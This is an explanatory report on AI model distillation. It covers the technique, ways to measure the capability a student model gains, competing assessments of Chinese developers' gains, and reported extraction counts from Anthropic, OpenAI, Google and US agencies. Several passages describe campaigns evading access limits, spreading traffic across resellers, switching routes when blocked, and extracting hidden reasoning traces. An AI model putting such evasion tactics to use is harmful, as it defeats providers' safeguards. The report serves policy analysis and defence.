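# Whether distillation campaigns accelerate a rival's AI, and how to measure what was transferred

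## What distillation is, and what it means to accelerate a rival

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A distillation campaign is an organised, large-scale effort by a company to collect a competitor's outputs for this purpose without permission. US developers have accused Chinese companies of such campaigns since the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in early 2025. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) recounts that the White House's science office made the same accusation in April 2026. Its publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is a Washington think tank that argues for countermeasures. Researchers disagree about how much the students gained, partly because the words "distillation" and "accelerate" are used loosely.

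### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation is older than chatbots. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to transfer the ability of a large, slow network to a small one that is cheap enough to serve to many users. A network that classifies images assigns a probability to every label it knows. Given a picture of a BMW, it may assign "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still many times the probability it assigns "carrot". The ratios among these wrong answers hold information about how the large network generalises that the plain label "BMW" does not contain.

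To make the ratios count in training, Hinton and his co-authors softened them. The network computes a raw number z, the logit, for each label and converts the logits into probabilities by the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Take invented logits of 10 for BMW, 3 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.000006, and a student would learn little from them beyond "BMW". At T = 5 they are about 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, so the order of the wrong answers now has some pull. The student learns to reproduce the softened probabilities at the raised temperature, and T goes back to 1 when training is over.

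On a test set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they adjusted one parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

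### What changes when the interface returns only text

A language model works the same way. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. A developer who has the teacher's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can read all those probabilities and train the student to match them. A customer of a paid interface usually receives only the tokens drawn. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* states that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through such interfaces because they do not expose the information it needs. The article appeared in Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of the open model Olmo 3.

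The customer can still train on the text. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that after the words "the bug is in the" the teacher gives "parser" a probability of 0.6, "lexer" 0.3 and "test" 0.1, and the customer sees only the word drawn, "parser". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training target then assigns a probability of 1 to the token drawn and 0 to every other token, and training minimises −log p, where p is the student's probability for the drawn token. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a model to reproduce given example responses. The target omits the fact that "lexer" was half as likely as "parser", which the customer could estimate only by paying to ask the same question many times.

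Kim and Rush described the text-only method for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). A trained teacher translates all the training sentences, and the student trains on those translations as if they were normal data. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from proprietary models, still treats SFT on the teacher's text as the standard baseline. Besides omitting the teacher's probabilities, the text mixes the teacher's decisions with its writing style, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out for web-browsing models, and a small student has to learn both. Below, "distillation" means any training on a teacher's outputs unless stated otherwise.

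Longer outputs make up for some of the loss. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer, gives the student the intermediate steps as well as the result. Providers often hide or summarise these traces, partly for that reason. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's task: the agent's messages, its calls to tools such as a search engine or a code runner, the results of those calls, and the outcome. A single trajectory may take many exchanges, each made up of one request to a model and the model's response.

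### Where a teacher's outputs enter the making of a model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. The data and intermediate versions are public, so readers can see where teacher models were used. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, mostly crawled from the web. Olmo 3 used 5.5 to 5.9 trillion tokens for this. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, more selective set, here 100 billion tokens with much more mathematics, code and question answering. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 then went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples, followed by preference tuning on 200,000 pairs of responses, where the model learns to favour the better response in each pair. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems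 and its attempts are scored by a test, a rule or a grader. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Olmo 3's RL set held roughly 100,000 problems.

In the early stages, a teacher can clean data. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, edited an existing collection of worked mathematics for clarity and formatting without changing the reasoning, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion tokens of better text. A teacher can also produce new tasks, as when the Olmo developers had GPT-4o-mini turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions.

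Most people picture distillation happening during SFT. In the simplest case, a developer sends the teacher a request such as "explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old" and keeps the reply as the response to imitate. With reasoning traces, the developer also keeps the teacher's working. Ettinger and colleagues generated up to 16 worked responses to each programming problem with QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, and discarded the wrong ones using tests written by GPT-4.1, so two teachers contributed to each training example.

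Van Duijn and colleagues give a small example of a trajectory. One model invents a user who wants to know the weekend weather in Leiden and whether to bring an umbrella, and it specifies a forecasting tool. A second model calls the tool for both days in Leiden, receives "rain" for Saturday and "clear" for Sunday, and advises bringing an umbrella on Saturday. A checker then checks whether the call was well formed and the advice fits the forecast, and the developer keeps the record only if it passes. In a distillation campaign, the rival's model would serve as the second model, and perhaps also as the first model and the checker.

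Training a model to imitate another model's outputs can stop improving it. When the Olmo developers gave their already fine-tuned model further supervised fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3 32B, its performance fell. The same traces helped when the developers paired each one with a worse response from a tiny Qwen3 model and trained on the contrast between the two.

RL limits the teacher's role further because the student has to produce its own attempts. The teacher can still grade them. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, as CNAS observes, but judging whether an entire codebase has been translated into another programming language with every feature preserved takes a very capable grader. (In on-policy distillation, a related method, the teacher scores or corrects the student's attempts directly.) Producing the attempts takes most of the computing in RL, according to Interconnects,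 and having transcripts from another model does not remove that work.

A teacher's influence can also be indirect. Lambert's *The distillation panic*, published on Interconnects, describes developers who use a GPT model to make training data for a small tool that converts PDFs into clean text, run the tool over a large library, and train a new model on the result. Lambert asks whether that last model is distilled from GPT, and there is no agreed answer. Any count of "distilled" models or tokens depends on whether it includes such indirect cases.

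### Ordinary practice and forbidden practice

Developers routinely distil their own models. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the strong factual knowledge of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models mainly to distillation from the largest one. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet outranked the larger Claude Opus for a while, and Interconnects, judging from outside the company, credits much of this to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil from its models.

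Van Duijn and colleagues note that the terms of most commercial model interfaces forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. According to Interconnects, providers have seldom enforced that clause, and start-ups and research groups have very likely ignored it often. When asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI, Elon Musk answered "Partly." Lambert would not call distillation an "attack", but would speak of jailbreaking or abuse when a company tricks a model into revealing hidden traces or uses false identities.

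Permission matters less for measurement than it does in law, because a student model learns the same things from the same text whether or not its developer had a right to use that text. Experiments with freely available teachers are therefore evidence of what a campaign could achieve. The evidence is imperfect because the teachers in dispute are stronger and their best outputs are harder to get.

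### Three meanings of "accelerate"

In a public accusation quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic describes competitors acquiring capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". CNAS writes of faster and larger gains. These claims involve three different effects. A campaign may give the rival a higher score at a given date, let it reach the same score sooner, or let it reach the same score with less computing power or money. Evidence for one effect is often weak evidence for the others.

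For scores there is a convenient yardstick, the gap recovered:

R = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

R is 0 if the student learned nothing useful and 1 if it matched the teacher. It is negative if training made the student worse, and above 1 if the student overtook the teacher. The name adapts "performance gap recovered", a measure that *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) applied to the reverse situation, in which a weak model supervises a strong one. The digit experiment of 2015 gives R = (146 − 74) / (146 − 67), or 0.91. In the same paper's speech-recognition experiment, the baseline model classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, a group of ten models together 61.1%, and the distilled model 60.8%, so R is 0.86. Their word error rates were 10.9%, 10.7% and 10.7%, which gives an R of 1 for the same student, but this value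 rests on a difference of 0.2 percentage points. R is only as informative as the test used to calculate it, and it becomes erratic when the teacher's lead over the baseline is small.

R also doesn't account for what the rival would have done without the teacher. A developer denied one teacher turns to another model, its own models or paid experts. The counterfactual gain is the improvement over what the rival would have reached with its next best source of data. Suppose the teacher scores 70 on a coding test and the student scores 40. Training on the teacher's outputs raises the student's score by 18 points to 58, so R = 18/30 = 0.6. If the next best source was a freely downloadable teacher that would have raised the student's score to 52, the counterfactual gain is 6 points, a fifth of the original gap.

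The time those 6 points saved depends on how fast the rival was improving anyway. If its scores on this test were rising by 3 points a month, the campaign brought the result forward by two months; at 1 point a month, it did so by six. If the developer could have bought the 6 points with $4 million of extra data generation, and it spends $400 million a year on computing, the campaign saved it 1% of its annual computing budget. An R of 0.6 is compatible with all of these outcomes. A higher score also does not necessarily close the gap to the leader by the same amount. If the teacher's owner meanwhile releases a model that scores 80, the student's 18-point gain narrows the gap only from 30 points to 22.

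A campaign can also save a great deal of computing even if it doesn't improve the score. Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or some 1.4 million chip-hours, which Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating synthetic data for the Olmo 3 family took about 4.9 million chip-hours on a US government supercomputer. That machine's AMD chips are weaker than the H100, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but generating the data clearly took substantial compute. A developer that collects responses from a rival's interface uses the rival's chips for that work and pays fees instead. If the developer is mainly limited by money, it saves the difference between those fees and the cost of generating the data itself. Interconnects and CNAS both believe that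 Chinese developers are limited by chips, in which case buying responses amounts to getting more compute, and the benefit may be worth much more than the fees.

The counterfactual gain will also differ by skill. Many models can now serve as teachers for mathematics, so losing access to one makes little difference. At the time of Anthropic's accusation, Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agentic work, but he expected that advantage to fade within months.

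Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much distillation accelerates a rival. The clean experiment, as CNAS describes it, would be to train the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor either set of data. Even this experiment would overstate the gain from distillation unless the second run used the best substitute data the developer could have found.

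## Three views of how much distillation campaigns matter

Since outsiders cannot run that experiment, they base their arguments on providers' accounts of their own logs, the methods that Chinese developers publish, and the scores of finished models. US security agencies and the American companies that own the teachers hold that distillation is central to Chinese progress. Several independent researchers think it helps but leaves much of the work to the student's developer. A more mixed group, which includes an AI developer, policy writers and the Chinese government, says that the alarm is exaggerated or that nobody has shown it to be justified.

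### Distillation as the core of Chinese development

The boldest claim comes from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory published in September 2026 by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They say the companies spread their requests over resellers and cloud platforms, switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one, and run quality checks to detect a provider's countermeasures. The implied argument is that the companies would not build and maintain such systems for a marginal source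 of data.

The agencies also assert that the companies get "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and spend less on training, though they give no figures for either in their summary. They call the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek published for its V3 model misleading because, they say, it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models. On this reasoning, DeepSeek's training cost looks low partly because other companies had already paid to develop what it was learning.

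OpenAI had made a similar complaint on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on capabilities built by OpenAI and other US developers (Seetharaman and Arámburo, Reuters). According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, and it now reported "new, obfuscated methods" for evading its defences. In *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, concluded more broadly that Chinese developers rely on distillation to get around US export controls on advanced chips.

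Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Those companies have produced strong models despite restricted access to chips, which led some observers to conclude that clever engineering had defeated the export controls. If Anthropic is right, Chinese developers would look less efficient without access to American models. Anthropic adds that extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips, so it treats the campaigns as a further reason to keep the controls. Anthropic has an interest in this interpretation because it has consistently supported the controls and competes with the companies it accuses.

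Some of what Anthropic reports bears on how important the campaigns were, as well as how large. It caught MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model the campaign was for. When Anthropic released a new Claude model mid-campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax would have had less reason to hurry if it had thought any competent teacher model would do. Anthropic also describes two uses beyond collecting answers to imitate. The campaigns generated tasks that a student model could practise on during RL, and DeepSeek had Claude grade responses.

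The White House has been more guarded than the agencies. Asia Times reported that on 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, told the heads of government departments that foreign campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". In a passage quoted by Defense One (2026), he conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". That is compatible with the agencies' later claim, because a student model can owe most of its progress to a teacher model without matching its performance.

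Officials have since become more specific. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within a week Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop it, according to Gokce (2026) in *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*. The agencies repeated the charge in September. In November a US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The interview appeared in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, for which Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents.

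A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that one expensive query can be useful many times. A developer pays for the answer once and can reuse it in every later training run. In a November 2024 paper, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

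### A useful push with limits

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, accepted that the campaigns are real. Helen Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She said distillation "clearly provides a boost" but is unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese companies follow so closely behind American ones. She added that public information is not enough to determine how large a role it plays.

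Toner reasons that building a model takes algorithms, data and hardware, and that distillation mainly supplies data. It may let a developer shorten or skip some phases of the work, but it cannot provide a finished model. Rivals can also get American know-how in other ways. Researchers change employers and take ideas with them. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a firm that supplies training data to US developers. Toner also attributes some of China's advances to Chinese scientists' own inventions, and warns against making policy on the assumption that those advances rest solely on theft.

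*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power and capabilities of AI models, approaches the question through the shortage of chips. It starts from the estimate that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. To narrow such a gap, a technique has to help the poorer company more than the richer one. Training on a stronger model's outputs does this because it favours the company that is behind. Better algorithms don't obviously do so, because the richer company can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Copying published or rumoured ideas narrows the gap little, if at all, since ideas travel in both directions.

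Epoch therefore considers distillation the most compelling of these explanations for how companies with little compute might keep up. It guesses that the technique can make their compute go several times further, but not ten times. The gain is limited because a student much smaller than its teacher cannot absorb all of the teacher's skills, and distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. The leaders could also restrict their strongest models to internal use or selected customers. A developer that wants good reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to run RL itself. Epoch calls the evidence patchy and presents its estimate as a weak guess.

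Nathan Lambert reached a similar position from his experience building models. Responding in Interconnects to Anthropic's accusations in February 2026, he called the benefits of distillation "very jagged". If a developer has no training pipeline for a skill, quickly collecting data from the leading model can improve that skill enormously. In other cases the same effort may achieve little, and fitting another model's outputs into one's own training is a research problem. Lambert thought the data MiniMax and Moonshot had collected could meaningfully improve their post-training (the stages after pretraining and midtraining), but that DeepSeek's much smaller collection would make a negligible difference. He would not call distillation a crucial factor in these companies' post-training, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as a number of months.

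By August, Lambert thought the effect was shrinking. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* responds to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation now happens during RL and matters more than it used to. Lambert argues that the teacher mainly helps a developer get started, especially in a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead. A developer could gather some problems, buy worked answers from a leading model, and use them for a first round of SFT. It would then spend a long time generating and filtering more data before doing extensive RL. Since RL now accounts for more of a model's final performance, the bought answers account for less.

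Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, a complication that neither the agencies nor the companies mention. Developers of open reasoning models have had great difficulty adapting their methods to the strongest teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better. If that holds for Chinese developers too, the outputs of Claude and GPT may be less valuable to them than those models' rankings suggest.

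The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Lambert disagrees. Based on the timing of the two models, he thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence as a teacher on K3, though it could help later models.

Reuters reported that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations took the same middle position. They disputed the US official's claim that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

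### Legitimate, overstated or unproven

Part of the opposition is about whether distillation is legitimate rather than whether it works. On 9 September 2026, the day after the agencies' advisory came out, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, the spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry considered the accusation a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on it. In July, it had said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

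At least one American developer has trained a model on data from a Chinese one. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the supervised fine-tuning of its model Inkling. Sequoia, an investment firm, stresses that Kimi K2.5 is an open model from which Thinking Machines could lawfully learn, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of GPT and Claude. Chinese officials have privately left some room for that distinction. The Straits Times reported that at a meeting in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as standard practice and made no concrete commitments, but told US officials they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

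*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary for the legal publication Lawfare, makes an American version of the legitimacy argument. Sokhansanj argues that a distiller never enters the developer's systems and sees only what the model returns to its users. Copyright and patent law apply poorly to this conduct, and a company would struggle to claim as a trade secret the answers it sells to anyone with an account. The more likely offences are using false identities and evading blocks.

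None of this implies that the student learned little. The commerce ministry's argument even suggests the opposite, because American companies would be unlikely to train on Chinese models' outputs if they gained nothing from it.

Beren (2026) makes the technical case for a small effect in the blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren is a researcher at Zyphra, an AI developer that also trains on other models' outputs. Beren agrees that a strong model's outputs are an excellent way to get a student model started on reasoning, but attributes the large improvements to RL on problems with checkable answers. The hard parts of that RL are building varied practice tasks that the model cannot cheat on and checking the answers reliably, and a developer has to solve those for itself. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that RL could produce a reasoning model from a purely pretrained one without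 another model's reasoning traces, although the process was less efficient and the result somewhat odd.

Beren's other argument is that Chinese developers could replace distillation with data from human experts. American developers buy much of their best data from firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts and could build the same industry if it had to. Its developers query models instead because that is far cheaper and less trouble than managing people. This is an argument against the claim that Chinese progress would stall without American models to learn from. On this account, though, distillation still saves money, which is itself a form of acceleration.

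Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital makes a similar prediction in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, published in Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects). He predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback for the companies that rely on it. Independent developers would suffer most, because large technology companies have their own data, such as Xiaomi's from its devices and ByteDance's from its video services.

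Other sceptics point to what Chinese developers have invented. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) accepts that distillation helps start reasoning behaviour, but attributes R1's efficiency gain mainly to a change in RL. It also describes Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as homegrown.

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot did reply in July, when rumours spread that Kimi K3 was a distilled model. Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business with corporate customers, denied it and credited original changes to the model's design. The Chinese report 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, lists three of them:

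- A new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training, gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as Moonshot would otherwise need 40 trillion for. Huang says this halves the training cost of a given level of performance.
- The model relates the words of a text to one another by a method called linear attention, so that training on texts ten times as long costs only ten times as much. With ordinary attention, that part of the cost rises with the square of the length.
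- A change in how the model's layers pass information to each other allows K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, to train stably, and makes it 25% more efficient to run.

These figures are Moonshot's own, and even if they are right, they don't rule out a contribution from Claude. An efficient design helps a developer learn more from any data, including a rival's outputs, and Huang's explanation of the improvement is compatible with Moonshot having also trained on such outputs. Huang did get partial support from a critic of K3. Dean Ball, who heads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, publicly attacked the model because he thinks open models reduce the commercial return on frontier research. By 李's account, Ball acknowledged in the same post that distillation could not have produced K3's performance.

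China's foreign ministry answered Kratsios more broadly two days after Huang spoke, attributing the country's progress to "self-reliance". On the same day, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers were pointing to the lack of evidence for the claim. The agencies gave far more detail in September, but some of the dates, as written, do not fit. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3.

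Sokhansanj makes the most careful case that the effect is unproven. He asks whether distillation substantially improves models already near the frontier, or whether it mostly benefits smaller ones and helps only marginally elsewhere, for example in checking a model's performance. His main reason for doubt is that DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful, but it made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, about 150,000 by Anthropic's count. That comparison covers only Claude, and the agencies have since listed GPT, Gemini and Grok models among those DeepSeek distilled.

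He proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, study the matter before Congress writes stronger rules. It could test whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, whether the student keeps the teacher's safeguards, and whether open models that anyone can download would have given the same help.

### The facts in dispute

Some of these positions can be true together. In the earlier coding example, a US official could credit distillation with the student's whole 18-point rise, while Beren could say that access to the American model was worth only the 6 points that a free teacher could not have supplied. Both would be right. The remaining disagreements are about facts:

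- Did the companies collect enough to matter? The agencies speak of billions of tokens from several providers. Lambert and Sokhansanj both regard DeepSeek's known use of Claude as small, but Lambert thinks the other two companies gathered a useful amount.
- How much does a student learn from such data? Epoch and Lambert expect large gains on some skills and small ones on others, and Lambert warns that a strong teacher can be a poor one.
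- Does the data still make much difference when RL does so much of the work? Beren and Lambert think its role is mostly to get the student started. Anthropic's report that the campaigns also produced practice tasks and grades suggests a role in RL itself.
- Do the gains spread beyond the tasks in the data? If they don't, a campaign can raise a few benchmark scores without bringing the rival much closer to the leader in general, which is a possibility that worries Epoch.
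- What would the rival have achieved anyway? Beren and Xu believe that human experts, a company's own data or more RL could replace the American teachers before long. MiniMax's rush to the newest Claude model suggests that at least one developer did not regard the alternatives as equally good at the time.

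## What the reported campaigns collected, and which skills they targeted

Most of the published counts come from Anthropic, which released figures three times in 2026. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude between them. On 10 June, it wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes the letter, and Freifeld (2026) reported its figures for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic published the third set in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report that also covers espionage, fraud and other abuse.

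| Company | Disclosed in 2026 | Period | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not stated | over 150,000 | reasoning on varied tasks; grading against a rubric; politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | February | not stated | over 3.4 million | agentic work and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision; later, reasoning traces |
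| MiniMax | February | not stated | over 13 million | agentic coding; using and coordinating tools |
| Alibaba | June and September | 22 April to 5 June; May to July | over 28.8 million; over 151 million | reasoning traces on agentic tasks, software engineering and other long tasks |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | over 23 million | reasoning traces; answers to its own customers' requests |
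| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | reasoning traces; answers to its own customers' coding requests |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | September | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | reasoning traces; cleaning and grading of training data; in a separate campaign, cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | new answers to recorded user sessions; grading; practice environments |

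Adding these rows together would count some exchanges twice, because both of Alibaba's periods include 1 May to 5 June. Alibaba's two figures also imply very different daily rates. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million of those exchanges fell in the shared weeks, over 122 million of the later total would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its rate after Anthropic's letter, or Anthropic later traced earlier traffic to Alibaba that it had missed. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

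DeepSeek's figures changed the most. At its July rate of about 860,000 exchanges a day, it would have passed its February count in a little over four hours. Sokhansanj's argument from DeepSeek's light use of Claude therefore no longer works for DeepSeek's later models. As far as Claude is concerned, it still works for the earlier ones, because they could not have learned from traffic in July 2026.

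Anthropic says that some of the summer traffic consisted of requests from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers. The two companies passed these requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of such exchanges for training. The totals therefore include both data collection and something closer to unauthorised resale, in unknown proportions.

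### Reports from Google, OpenAI and the US agencies

The other providers have published much less. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts, which apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google does not name the company responsible or its country, but attributes such campaigns in general to private companies and researchers around the world. Google also says it recognised this campaign in real time and protected the model's reasoning traces, so whoever sent the prompts probably got less than one would expect from the number of prompts.

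OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt in July to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests seeking this reasoning from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether a single organisation was behind all the activity.

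OpenAI's sixteen thousand requests are not directly comparable with Anthropic's millions, because OpenAI counted requests that fitted a particular pattern over two days, while Anthropic counted all the traffic it attributed to a company over weeks or months. OpenAI also counted attempts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and did not say which models the users targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

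The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI covers more providers but has no counts by company. It does list many teacher models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models for most of the companies and Grok models for DeepSeek and Moonshot. A model's presence on a company's list does not prove that the company broke any rules to learn from it. Moonshot's list, for example, includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and use.

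Anthropic and the agencies both say Chinese developers evaded the limits on who may use the models and extracted reasoning that the providers try to hide.

### Why they chose these skills

In February Anthropic said that the three campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, the abilities that most distinguished Claude from other models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe Claude that way, but Lambert, who has no stake in Claude's sales, rated its agentic work similarly. The counterfactual gain from distillation is largest where one teacher model is clearly ahead.

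The agencies describe a wider and more ordinary range of skills. They say DeepSeek collected data on legal tasks, creative and occupational writing, and question answering. Alibaba wanted customer-service dialogue, image and character creation, and software engineering. StepFun wanted coding and agentic skills for its Step 4 model. Several models could have taught many of these skills, so the lists fit less well with the idea that companies used American models only for what they could not get elsewhere. Cost and convenience may explain much of this use.

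Reasoning traces appear in nearly every recent case, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls them especially valuable training data. An agent that fixes a bug may return only three changed lines of code, but its trace may also record that it considered two other files as the source of the bug, how it ruled them out, and why it rejected a simpler repair. A student model trained only on the three lines has to infer those steps. Alibaba's campaign concentrated on traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which Anthropic says Alibaba turned into SFT data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

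Other requests had Claude evaluate text. DeepSeek's February traffic included grading answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each, which could provide the scores for RL. Lambert doubted in Interconnects that DeepSeek had connected Claude directly to a live RL run, because DeepSeek spread its access over so many accounts. He thought the traffic was more likely a small team's experiment. Zhipu's use was larger and more routine. It had Claude judge other models' outputs, score and filter training data, write tasks with solutions and tests, and clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June and says that most of them were for cleaning. A single training example could therefore account for several exchanges.

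Xiaomi recorded users' coding sessions with its MiMo models and ran those sessions through Claude to produce data for SFT and RL. Claude also reconstructed the users' software environments so that a student model could practise in them. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to attract international developers whose sessions it could use. Its evidence is that most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending, which is suggestive but could have other explanations.

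Some companies also used Claude for engineering work. Alibaba used it to help build internal infrastructure, RL environments and new model architectures. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used it to write a distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. Such work can speed up a rival's research even if no student model trains on the outputs. But it is not distillation, and a ban on distillation would not take away the ordinary coding assistants that developers everywhere use for it.

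MiniMax provides the clearest evidence of how a company chose between teachers. Anthropic reported that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. MiniMax evidently wanted the newest teacher for at least part of its agentic coding data. The quick switch is weaker evidence of how much better it expected that teacher to be, because switching models in an automated system may only require changing a name in the settings, and more than half of the traffic did not move.

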